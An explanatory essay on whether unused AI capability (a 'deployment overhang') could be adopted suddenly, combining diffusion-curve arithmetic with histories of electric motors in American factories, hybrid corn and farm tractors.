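# Deployment overhang: could lagging AI adoption catch up suddenly, and how hard would it hit?

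## The argument that unused AI capability could be released suddenly

A deployment overhang is usable AI capability that firms, armies and households do not yet use. Technologies usually become available well before they are widely used, and the gap usually closes slowly. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, as farms did with tractors. Some people who study AI expect a more abrupt change. They argue that unused capability is accumulating, and that an easier product, a fall in price or fear of a rival could bring much of it into use within a few years, before workers, lenders and governments have adapted. Others, most prominently the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread about as electricity and the internet did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes their thesis as gradual change over decades rather than a sudden shock from superintelligence.

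### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the clearest early version of the argument in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The strongest models at the time were chatbots of the GPT-4 class. Aschenbrenner compared such a model to a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and spoken to none of the team. The model could also think coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and it had few ways to use a computer. Aschenbrenner expected developers to fix all of these problems by about 2027 and produce a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a firm could take on much as it hires a person. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

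Before a firm can get much value from any model short of the drop-in worker, it has to do a lot of tedious work, such as creating new workflows and infrastructure. The drop-in worker would need little of this. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that this work would take longer than the remaining technical progress. Firms would then still be partway through installing earlier models when the drop-in worker appeared, and they could skip the rest of the work. Economic value would lag behind capability for some years and then jump toward it. Aschenbrenner called this effect a "sonic boom", though he wrote only that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous".

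That leap mixes two things. Part of it is capability that earlier models already had and nobody had harnessed. The rest is new, because the drop-in worker is a better model than those before it. Only the unharnessed capability of the earlier models is an overhang in the strict sense, and it could come into use even if AI research stopped tomorrow. (The word also has a separate use, for spare computing power that developers could put into training a model or into letting it reason for longer, and Aschenbrenner uses it that way too.)

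The passage is a 2024 forecast that has only partly come true. Agents now do long stretches of software work on their own, but a general drop-in worker has not arrived. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) pointed out in November that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but still cannot do a video editor's job.

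### Four conditions for a sudden shock

Unused capability produces a sudden shock only if four conditions hold together:

1. The unused capability is real.
2. It accumulates.
3. What holds it back can give way for many adopters at once.
4. Release outruns adjustment.

If systems that excel on tests cannot do the work that the tests stand for, the unused capability is not real. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, held roughly this view and called talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that cannot learn on the job. Patel had no doubt that a truly human-like AI would spread fast, because it could read a firm's whole message archive in minutes and the firm could copy a proven model without the usual risk of a bad hire. A new capability could therefore cause a shock without any overhang. Patel now thinks this prospect is closer, and in *The avalanche that hit math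 is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Unused capability accumulates when AI capability grows faster than its use. A firm can use more AI every year and still fall further behind what the models could do for it. The gap does not grow if firms take up each model about as quickly as developers improve on it, or if progress stalls and users catch up. A firm that ignored three generations of models can start with the fourth, so a large gap need not take a proportionately long time to close.

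Many firms can adopt AI at once if the same barrier holds them back. If most are waiting because agents are unreliable or expensive, one better or cheaper agent lets them adopt together. But if each firm is held back by its own old software, scattered data and cautious lawyers, firms overcome these barriers one at a time and total use rises smoothly. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* supports this second view. It argues that turning a few general systems into the many specialized ones an economy needs takes an enormous amount of costly customization. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how exacting each company's needs are and whether suppliers can reach sufficient scale.

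Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a middle position in an interview with Patel in February 2026. According to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he said that the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but that it still had to sell its product to customers in several steps. On this account, adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, expects the future to stay very uneven "until suddenly parts of it aren't anymore". Sudden changes in the parts can still add up to gradual change overall. If a thousand tasks each shifted from people to AI within a month, but in different months spread over twenty years, adoption across the economy would follow a slow curve.

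Limited computing capacity can restrict a sudden release of unused AI capability even when demand exists. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions within days of releasing its model Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted one. Copying software costs almost nothing, but running it for millions of new users takes chips and data centers that must already exist.

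The last condition is that the people and institutions affected adapt more slowly than the technology spreads. A lender who can reprice loans every month has less to fear from a fast catch-up than a worker with one trade and a twenty-year mortgage. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models an economy in which one parameter sets how quickly firms automate the tasks that AI can already do. When the parameter is small, institutions have time to absorb the displacement of workers, but a large value makes the downward spiral that the model describes more likely to take hold.

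### What could set off a catch-up

People who expect a sudden catch-up, the period in which use rises toward what the technology could already do, point to three possible triggers:

- Easier integration: an agent arrives that works inside a firm's existing software and routines, so the firm no longer has to redesign the work first.
- Cheaper agents: the cost of an AI doing a task drops below the cost of a person doing it, in many firms at about the same time.
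- Competitive panic: a rival's move convinces firms or armies that waiting is more dangerous than adopting in haste.

Falling costs can release unused AI capability suddenly, even if the models don't improve. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) splits the cost of an AI system into a fixed training cost, T, and a running cost per deployment, M. With n deployments, each costs T/n + M. If training costs $10 million, each deployment's share is $1 million with ten deployments and $10,000 with a thousand. Each new adopter therefore makes the next adoption cheaper, and the paper predicts cascades of adoption. The formula also implies that adoption would be somewhat staggered, because large firms with many uses for a system would reach the point of substituting AI for human labor before small firms do.

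In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people who expect rapid diffusion think commercial and geopolitical rivalry will make adoption urgent. Proponents of this view also argue that a sufficiently capable AI might solve the problems of its own installation, which no earlier technology could do. Sceptics answer that regulators, liability, organizational change and the building of physical infrastructure will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can settle the disagreement, because the data describe systems that cannot yet install themselves.

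### OpenAI's "capability overhang"

OpenAI called much the same gap the capability overhang. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which the company published in January, defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), from the same month, described it in terms of the value that people, businesses and countries capture. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's program for governments, described it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. He warned that a few countries could pull ahead in ways that others would find hard to reverse.

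OpenAI's worry is mainly about who gains and who falls behind, and it does not depend on a sudden release of unused capability. OpenAI expects the gap to persist or widen if nobody acts, and the remedies it offers, such as school programs and skills certificates, would take years to work.

OpenAI's main figure compares users who pay for the same ChatGPT Plus plan. A power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as much of what OpenAI calls "thinking capabilities" as the median user. The measure counts reasoning tokens, the fragments of text a model generates while working out an answer. Part of the difference is that power users send more messages, but they also use almost three times as much per message. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as much as the typical Plus user, and the leading countries use three times as much per person as the lagging ones. OpenAI concedes that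 the comparison is an imperfect proxy, because the habits of heavy users do not show how much the models could do.

Critics noted that the complaint came from a company that sells AI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, called the talk of a gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that enough people want. If most people cannot think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, the fault may lie with the product. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology site heise online, observed that heavier use would benefit OpenAI first of all, and that the figures do not establish a causal link between use and productivity. It also questioned OpenAI's finding that 19% of active users on its business plan had never tried data analysis, since some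 of them may have no data to analyze.

The sevenfold figure could be right despite the commercial motive behind it, but it is only weak evidence that the unused capability is real. Heavy users of almost any tool use it several times as much as typical users, and the ratio doesn't show whether typical users are missing an opportunity or just have less need for the tool. It also doesn't show how fast anyone could release the unused capability.

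### How to measure the sharpness of a catch-up

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among those who could use it, together with its deeper use by those who already have it. Plotted over time, adoption usually follows an S-curve: slow while few people know the technology, fast in the middle, and slow again as only the reluctant remain. The standard formula is the logistic function,

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

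where A(t) is the level of adoption at time t, K is the final level, t₀ is the midpoint at which adoption reaches half of K, and b sets the steepness.

The 10–90 time is the number of years that adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. Adoption reaches 10% when the exponential term equals 9, which happens (ln 9)/b years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% when the term equals 1/9, the same number of years after the midpoint. The 10–90 time is therefore 2(ln 9)/b = (ln 81)/b, or about 4.4/b. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where adoption rises by b/4 of the final level per year. Since b is about 4.4 divided by the 10–90 time, the peak yearly change is about 110 divided by the 10–90 time, in percentage points of the final level.

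A catch-up that takes 30 years to go from 10% to 90% complete peaks at about 3.7 percentage points a year, while one that takes 4 years peaks near 27. If the technology eventually displaces a fifth of the workers in an occupation, the slower catch-up removes about 0.7% of the jobs in its worst year and the faster one removes more than 5%. An occupation with forty-year careers and an even spread of ages loses about 2.5% of its members to retirement every year, so employers could handle the slower catch-up by hiring fewer young people, but the faster one would force them to dismiss workers.

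A fast catch-up also leaves equipment suppliers with more capacity than they need to fill later replacement orders. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) shows that output must overshoot its long-run level when the characteristic deployment time (1/b in the logistic formula) is less than a quarter of the equipment's lifespan. For equipment that lasts 30 years, output would overshoot with a deployment time of 4 years but not 12.

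The logistic curve assumes a fixed ceiling, which is a weakness when it is applied to AI. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single curve underestimates the ceiling of a general technology, because new capabilities keep raising it before adopters have caught up with the old ones. The paper instead uses three overlapping curves, one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for autonomous systems. Unused capability accumulates as the ceiling rises ahead of adoption. Because the final level is unknown, nobody can yet calculate a true 10–90 time for AI. The largest yearly change is a safer measure for unfinished cases.

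### Wide but shallow adoption

User counts can make a technology look further along than it is because they don't measure depth of use, meaning how much of their work adopters do with it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but the slow-diffusion camp that Sarma and colleagues describe would measure progress by deep integration into the economy rather than by sign-ups. In a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan cited older estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

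The breadth and depth of AI use can follow separate S-curves with different 10–90 times. A catch-up in depth would barely show up in surveys of whether people use AI at all, since most of those involved would have answered yes years before. It could also run faster than the original spread, because accounts, contracts and some security approvals are already in place. Adopters would still face integration costs, which are everything they spend beyond the price of the technology, on redesign, training, data, security and approval.

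That can take years, as it did with personal computers. A Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) found that computers slightly reduced productivity for the first four years, produced statistically significant gains only after eight, and had their peak effect, about 0.6 percentage points, in year 12. Components stayed expensive through the 1980s, and many applications became valuable only once enough people were connected. If AI followed the same path after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 as computers did after the PC's launch in 1981, gains would appear around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034. Aschenbrenner in effect argues that a drop-in technology, one that replaces the old input without reorganizing the work around it, would avoid this delay.

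### Five facts for comparing cases

Past and present cases of late adoption differ in almost everything, but five facts about each make them comparable:

- The length of the lag, in years, from the point at which the technology was usable to the start of its rapid adoption.
- The trigger that started the catch-up, if there was one.
- The 10–90 time, for width or for depth, or an estimate of it where adoption is unfinished.
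- The largest yearly change, in percentage points.
- Who bore the cost, whether workers, owners of the old equipment, lenders or customers.

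## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1930

People who expect AI to spread slowly often point to the electric motor. American factories first used motors in about 1883, but in 1899 motors still made up less than 5% of the horsepower capacity that drove factory machinery. Their share reached 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traced the change through the engineering journals of the time.

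The economic historian Paul David made this history famous among economists in 1990 with his article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. By then, computers had spread widely without much visible effect on productivity. David compared them with the dynamo, or electric generator, which also took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to reorganize their plants around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same history to support their view that AI will spread gradually.

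### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. According to estimates Devine collected, turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or factory stopped.

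At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one motor could drive more than a thousand looms. This drop-in replacement changed only the source of power, and the factory worked much as before.

From the early 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft, an arrangement called "group drive". General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive let one department run while the rest of the plant was idle, and it cut a typical factory's coal use by 20% to 25%.

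The largest change came with "unit drive", which put a motor on each machine and did away with the overhead shafts. Owners could now arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, and move one machine without stopping its neighbors. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) credits unit drive with making possible single-story factories where materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901, Columbia University professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Those reports came from early adopters speaking at engineering meetings, so they probably describe the better results.

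### Why owners waited

The obvious benefit of a motor was a lower fuel bill, but Devine puts energy at only 0.5% to 3% of production costs. The bigger benefit was higher output, but an owner had to redesign the plant to get it. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Toolmakers had to adapt too, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had fitted only 30% of their product line for individual motors. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses.

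David and Wright argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because an owner would lose money by scrapping a serviceable factory built around steam or water power. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

Cheap power also came late. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, so a firm that wanted motors usually needed a power plant too. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of motor capacity. Steam turbines and larger networks had lowered the utilities' costs, and David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum in 1914–1917, when utility rates fell substantially in real terms. This price drop is the closest thing to a trigger here, although it took several years and reached different regions at different times.

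Some utilities paid part of their customers' integration costs. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. Utilities still had more success with new factories than with firms that already owned generators.

### How fast the share rose

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer report from 1982, gives the horsepower behind the shares:

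| Year | Electric motors (thousand hp) | All factory drive (thousand hp) | Electric share | Average yearly rise since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 475 | 9,853 | 4.8% | – |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 18,563 | 24.7% | 2.0 points |
| 1919 | 15,612 | 29,394 | 53.1% | 2.8 points |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 43,158 | 78.4% | 2.5 points |
| 1939 | 44,827 | 52,055 | 86.1% | 0.8 points |

The 10–90 time, the time motors took to go from 10% to 90% of their final share of drive capacity, depends on what that final share is. Devine wrote in 1982 that motors provided just over 85% of drive capacity, so the share had hardly changed since 1939 and 86% is a reasonable ceiling. The 10% and 90% points are then shares of 8.6% and about 77.5%.

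Data for three more years help to date these two levels. Devine gives electric motor capacity for 1904, 1914 and 1925, and Jerome's *Measures of Change in Mechanization* (1934) gives total factory horsepower for the same years. The two sources count the total slightly differently, but their factory totals for 1899, 1909, 1919 and 1929 agree to within 1%. Dividing motor capacity by total horsepower gives electric shares of about 11% in 1904, 37% in 1914 and 70% in 1925. Linear interpolation between the dates puts the share at 8.6% in 1902 and 77.5% in late 1928, so the 10–90 time was about 27 years. If the ceiling is instead 100%, a logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 shares gives 31 years.

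The share rose fastest from 1914 to 1919, by almost 16 percentage points, or 3.1 points a year. The rise in a single year may have been somewhat larger. A logistic curve that takes 27 years to go from 10% to 90% of an 86% ceiling peaks at about 3.5 points a year.

The share began to rise quickly around 1900, about fifteen years after Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. Devine thinks some manufacturers went directly from steam to unit drive. Aschenbrenner expects firms still installing earlier AI models to make a similar leap. Such leaps did not produce a steep national curve in the case of factories.

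Horsepower capacity is an imperfect measure of use, as Jerome warned. Not all the motors in a factory run at once, so a factory with many small motors has more rated capacity than one with a single engine doing the same work. The later shares therefore probably overstate how much of the work electricity did.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

The benefits of electrification seem to have arrived abruptly, a fact that accounts of its slow spread often leave out. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the combined input of labor and capital) grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929, as David and Wright show, it grew by more than 5% a year. Trend growth in labor productivity rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929.

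Productivity growth accelerated in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. The exception was transportation equipment, which had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger compared growth that rises everywhere to yeast and growth that appears in scattered places to mushrooms. David and Wright argue that growth in the 1920s was the yeast kind, and that electrification was one of the common causes.

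This surge does not show up in the adoption figures. The electric share rose a little more slowly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, while productivity growth increased at least fivefold. A likely explanation is that factories that already used electricity began using it more productively. Nobody collected statistics on how factories distributed power internally, but the ratio of drive capacity to capital was roughly flat from 1889 to 1919, then rose by more than a third in the next ten years. Devine attributes the rise mainly to unit drive, with its many extra motors.

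Higher wages and an investment boom contributed alongside electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had brought more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. It stopped during the war, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 then closed it off. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a stronger reason to save labor, and the investment boom gave them the money to build new plants. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, a later version of the essay, David and Wright (2003) conclude that a new technology's impact typically depends on such coincidences of timing.

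Other economists give electricity less credit. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) re-estimated productivity in 38 sectors from 1899 to 1941. They found slower growth than earlier researchers had, partly because they allowed more for the rising quality of the workforce. They also rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity drove productivity growth, and credited an American system in which better producers readily displaced worse ones. An earlier version, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, also argued against the yeast explanation. Their argument is about what caused growth across the whole private economy, so it is compatible with a surge in manufacturing. Studies of that surge attribute between a quarter and a half of it to electrification. On a growth rate of 5% a year, that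 would be 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the entire earlier rate.

The surge followed a long lag but lasted a decade, so whether it was sudden depends on the definition. Engineers were describing unit drive in 1891, and most factories did without it for another thirty years, so unused capability had clearly accumulated. Cheap power and the investment boom then reached many industries together. The surge did not cause mass unemployment. According to the index that Devine reproduces, manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929 while total hours of work fell by 5%, after rising by a quarter in the previous decade. Jerome's census figures show 9.0 million factory wage earners in 1919 and 8.35 million in 1927, with most of the loss recovered by 1929. Factories stopped adding workers just as the supply of new immigrants ended, which may have eased the adjustment.

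Economists also disagree about whether the gains lagged behind adoption. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Martin Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries that needed more or less energy, in counties nearer to or farther from early hydroelectric plants. They found that electricity brought rapid, lasting gains in labor productivity and that factories quickly reorganized. If they are right, the main delay was in getting electricity to the factories, and owners needed less time to learn how to use it than David's account implies.

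### Evidence from plants in North Carolina

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state labor reports to follow 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Unlike national totals, these mill-level data can show what happened inside a factory when it electrified. The share of mills using any electricity rose from 5% to 83% over those years, an average of 3.7 percentage points a year.

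Damron compared the change in each mill that electrified with the change in mills that did not, which controls for lasting differences such as a better location. Output rose by about 14% and output per worker by about 10%, while the number of employees did not change significantly. Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain, and mills did not run more night shifts or make better cloth, so Damron credits the reorganization of the factory floor. A comparison between mills is consistent with this. Fully electric mills produced about 11% more per worker than mills without electricity, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water had no measurable advantage.

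The gains did not reach all workers. The highest wages in a mill rose by about 4.5% for men and 3% for women, but the lowest wages did not change for either sex. Damron infers from these wages that electricity raised the return to skill, perhaps because mills with a better layout needed fewer people to carry materials. The reports do not measure skill directly.

In other industries, Damron could match 1,140 plants between 1915 and 1920. Those that electrified raised output per worker by about 25% and average wages by about 17%. Labor's share of output fell by 1.7 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. A comparison across all plants shows a clearer difference of 3.7 points, though the plants that electrified may also have differed in other ways.

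The slow adopters were mostly plants that already had cheap power or couldn't easily get electricity. Water power cost little once a mill had built its waterworks, and mills that used it were less likely to switch to electricity than mills that ran on steam. Plants within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric station were more likely to use electricity than those farther away. Corporations were ahead of individual owners in adopting electricity, mainly because they were in different industries and had more capital.

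Much of the cost of the transition fell on owners of old plants, especially where the industry was long established. In 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts mills. Damron suggests that the younger southern industry could move ahead of New England because it had less old equipment to protect.

### What carries over to software

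To electrify, a factory owner had to buy motors, wait for power lines and often put up a new building, while a firm can install software in a day and remove it a month later. The 27-year figure can't serve as a forecast for AI because it includes delays that AI adopters don't face. The mills that opened in North Carolina after 1919 give some idea of adoption without those delays. Of 136 new mills, 117 used electricity. Of the other 19, three had taken over an existing factory and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. Nearly all owners who could build a new mill and buy power chose electricity.

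New firms can likewise organize around AI from the start, and if they take customers from older ones, AI use could rise quickly even if few established firms change how they work. AI still needs physical equipment, but suppliers build most of it in shared data centers, so expanding one data center can serve many adopters.

Firms adopting AI also need to reorganize work, as factories did when they adopted electric motors. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves every procedure unchanged is doing something similar to a factory that connected a motor to an old line shaft. Personal computers, like AI, didn't require firms to put up new buildings, but their productivity gains still took years to appear. The history of electrification offers no evidence on whether AI could speed up this reorganization by helping with its own installation.

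## Hybrid corn and tractors on American farms

American farmers could plant hybrid corn on the same land with the same tools, so it was close to a drop-in technology. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Tractors took several decades to replace horses. Economists have long disagreed about why, and one explanation is that for much of that time many farmers had no good reason to buy a tractor.

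### Hybrid corn, state by state

Ordinary corn is open-pollinated, meaning the wind carries pollen between plants at random. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing selected inbred lines, and the best crosses yield more than ordinary corn. Seed from the first crosses was too expensive to sell. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed a cheaper method, the double cross, which crosses two hybrids. Farmers could buy hybrid seed in commercial quantities from the early 1930s.

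The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the hybrid share of corn acreage in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He first estimated the ceiling K by eye, trying different values until the points fell close to a straight line on logistic graph paper. Rearranging the logistic formula then gives

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

where P is the hybrid share in year t. The right-hand side is a straight line, so ordinary least squares gives its slope, b, from which the 10–90 time follows. His estimates for five states imply very different speeds:

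| State | Year it reached 10% of ceiling | Slope b | Ceiling K | 10–90 time | Peak yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 years | 25.5 points |
| Ohio | 1937 | 0.69 | 100% | 6.4 years | 17.3 points |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 years | 10.6 points |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 years | 6.8 points |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 years | 10.2 points |

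Alabama farmers started planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa farmers did. Griliches attributed the delay to the supply of seed rather than to the farmers, who had no suitable hybrids before the mid-1940s. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season does poorly much farther south, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. He called hybrid corn the invention of "a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn per square mile, where selling was cheapest.

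Griliches therefore separated the date when good seed became available from the speed at which farmers adopted it. He dated availability to the year an area reached 10% of its ceiling. As a check, he searched yield test records for the first year hybrids clearly beat the old varieties. The two measures ranked the areas in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), with the 10% date about two years later on average. Once Alabama's farmers could buy good seed, they adopted it faster than Tennessee's did.

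Hybrids took much longer to spread across the country than across Iowa because regions started at different times. They covered about 0.1% of national corn acreage in 1933, passed 70% only in the mid-1940s and reached 96% in 1960. Breeding hybrids for each locality resembles the costly customization that Brookings expects to slow AI. It delayed the start in many places but did not prevent fast adoption once local hybrids existed.

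### Why profit predicted speed

Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, usually estimated at 15% to 20%. A farmer on rich land therefore gained more bushels per acre than one on poor land, and a farmer with more acres of corn gained more in total. Corn acreage per farm and average yield before hybrids together accounted for about two-thirds of the differences between states in how fast farmers adopted hybrids.

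Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, argued that a larger reward produces a faster response and that people notice a large difference sooner than a small one. A farmer comparing two fields can easily mistake a gain of two bushels for luck with the weather, but a gain of ten bushels is much harder to dismiss. Farmers could also make the comparison at little cost by planting hybrids as only part of their corn crop, and almost all of them did this the first time they tried hybrids.

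Rural sociologists objected that profit could not be the whole explanation. If it were, farmers would adopt a practice as soon as someone demonstrated its advantage, but many waited years, and those with the most to gain were often the last. The sociologists put more weight on education, personality and contacts between neighbors. Griliches replied that these factors help determine who adopts first, but vary too little between regions to explain why Iowa adopted hybrid corn faster than Tennessee. He admitted that the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because poor corn land and poor people were usually found in the same places.

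*Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* (Skinner and Staiger, 2005) recounts that Griliches partly conceded the dispute in 1962, when he wrote that his approach could come as close to the sociologists' as anyone wished if "profitability" allowed for differences in information and attitudes to risk. The paper's own evidence favors the sociologists more than he did. States that adopted hybrid corn early also tended to be early with tractors and, around 2000, with beta blockers, cheap drugs that reduce deaths after heart attacks. Early adoption was correlated with high school graduation rates in 1928 and with strong community ties, but not with income per person. Corn profits cannot explain what doctors prescribed sixty years later, so some places seem to adopt useful technologies faster for reasons other than profit.

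### Was the early seed worth buying?

Griliches assumed that hybrids were clearly better from the start. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, disputes this using field trials in Iowa, where volunteer farmers grew hybrid and non-hybrid corn side by side. Between 1926 and 1933 hybrids yielded only about 9% more, or four to six extra bushels an acre at best. Hybrid seed cost about $6 a bushel, which planted three acres, so a farmer paid about $2 an acre. At the 1931 and 1932 corn price of 32 cents a bushel, he needed more than six extra bushels an acre to break even. This result depends heavily on the Depression price, since 2.5 bushels would have been enough at the late-1920s price of 80 cents.

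Seed companies took on some of the farmers' risk, much as Detroit Edison had done for factories by lending them motors. Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest, offered hesitant farmers free seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. Its founder, Henry A. Wallace, also promoted hybrids as Secretary of Agriculture from 1933. But hybrids made farmers dependent on seed companies, because seed saved from a hybrid crop does badly the next year. Farmers had to buy more every spring and no longer needed their skill in selecting seed from their own fields.

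Sutch argues that the drought of 1936 triggered farmers' switch to hybrid corn. In many parts of Iowa, hybrids yielded about twice as much as other corn that summer, and the following year the hybrid share of acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois. Seed companies spent part of their new profits on research, and the better hybrids that resulted persuaded farmers who weren't worried about drought to switch too.

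The timing fits, but Sutch's comparison of 44 districts shows only a small local effect from the drought. Districts that lost an extra ten percentage points of their yield in 1936 reached 40% adoption about two months sooner, on average. Districts that grew ten more bushels an acre in a normal year reached it about two and a half years sooner, which supports Griliches. Ohio was largely outside the worst drought, but adoption there still rose 18 percentage points in 1937, while Kansas, at the drought's center, did not reach 10% of its ceiling until about 1940. If the drought did set off the rush, it probably did so mainly through news and advertising, which could reach farmers who had lost little of their crop.

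### Why tractors took decades

Only one American farm in 28 had a tractor at the 1920 census, according to Commercial Motor's *American Farming Statistics*. The number of tractors grew slowly until 1940 and faster afterward. Their inflation-adjusted price had fallen sharply between 1910 and 1920, but was no lower in the 1940s than in the 1920s. Farmers of the 1920s therefore seemed slow to recognize a good investment, and economists proposed obstacles to explain the delay, such as poor access to credit and farms too small to make full use of a tractor.

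*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) showed that a model without any such obstacles produces much the same slow curve. Farmers in the model can rent any amount of tractor, horse or land, so nobody needs the money to buy a whole machine. They know how to use everything, and each year they choose the most profitable mix at that year's prices and wages. Tractors and horses both provide pulling power and need workers, but farmers can replace labor more easily with tractors than with horses.

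Two changes then drive adoption, the first in tractor quality and the second in wages. Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate how much useful service a typical tractor provided. Their index more than doubled over the period, so tractors became much better while their price stayed stable. Real farm wages stagnated from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. While labor was cheap, farmers lost little by keeping horses, which took more labor to work.

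Expected improvement also gives farmers a reason to wait. The cost of using a machine for a year is its price today minus what it will be worth next year, discounted for interest:

yearly cost = p₀ − (1 − d)p₁ / (1 + r)

Here p₀ is the price of a new machine now, p₁ the price of an equally good new one next year, d the yearly wear and r the interest rate. Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, wears by 10% a year and the interest rate is 5%. If prices hold steady, a year's use costs about $143, before fuel and repairs. If an equally good new tractor costs 10% less next year, a year's use costs about $229, because the old tractor loses value faster.

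The model closely tracks the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. Manuelli and Seshadri set it to match the use of tractors and horses in the first and last of those years, so the years in between are the real test. The model also follows farm employment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73, but after 1940 its number of horses falls faster than the actual number did. Although the model leaves out friction, Manuelli and Seshadri used five-year averages of prices and wages as inputs, and they acknowledge that this partly substitutes for adjustment costs.

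In their main experiments, they reran the model with one factor held at its 1910 level. With wages held fixed, it predicted about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. With quality held fixed, its predictions were far too low in every decade, especially after 1940. Holding the price of horses fixed made almost no difference.

### A slow curve without idle capability

A long lag therefore does not prove that farmers were neglecting a technology they could have used profitably. The tractors of 1910 were less capable than those that would replace most horses in the 1950s, and wages were not yet high enough to make the switch profitable. If Manuelli and Seshadri are right, a sudden switch to tractors in 1925 would not have produced a large gain. Likewise, firms that leave AI systems unused may not be forgoing large gains.

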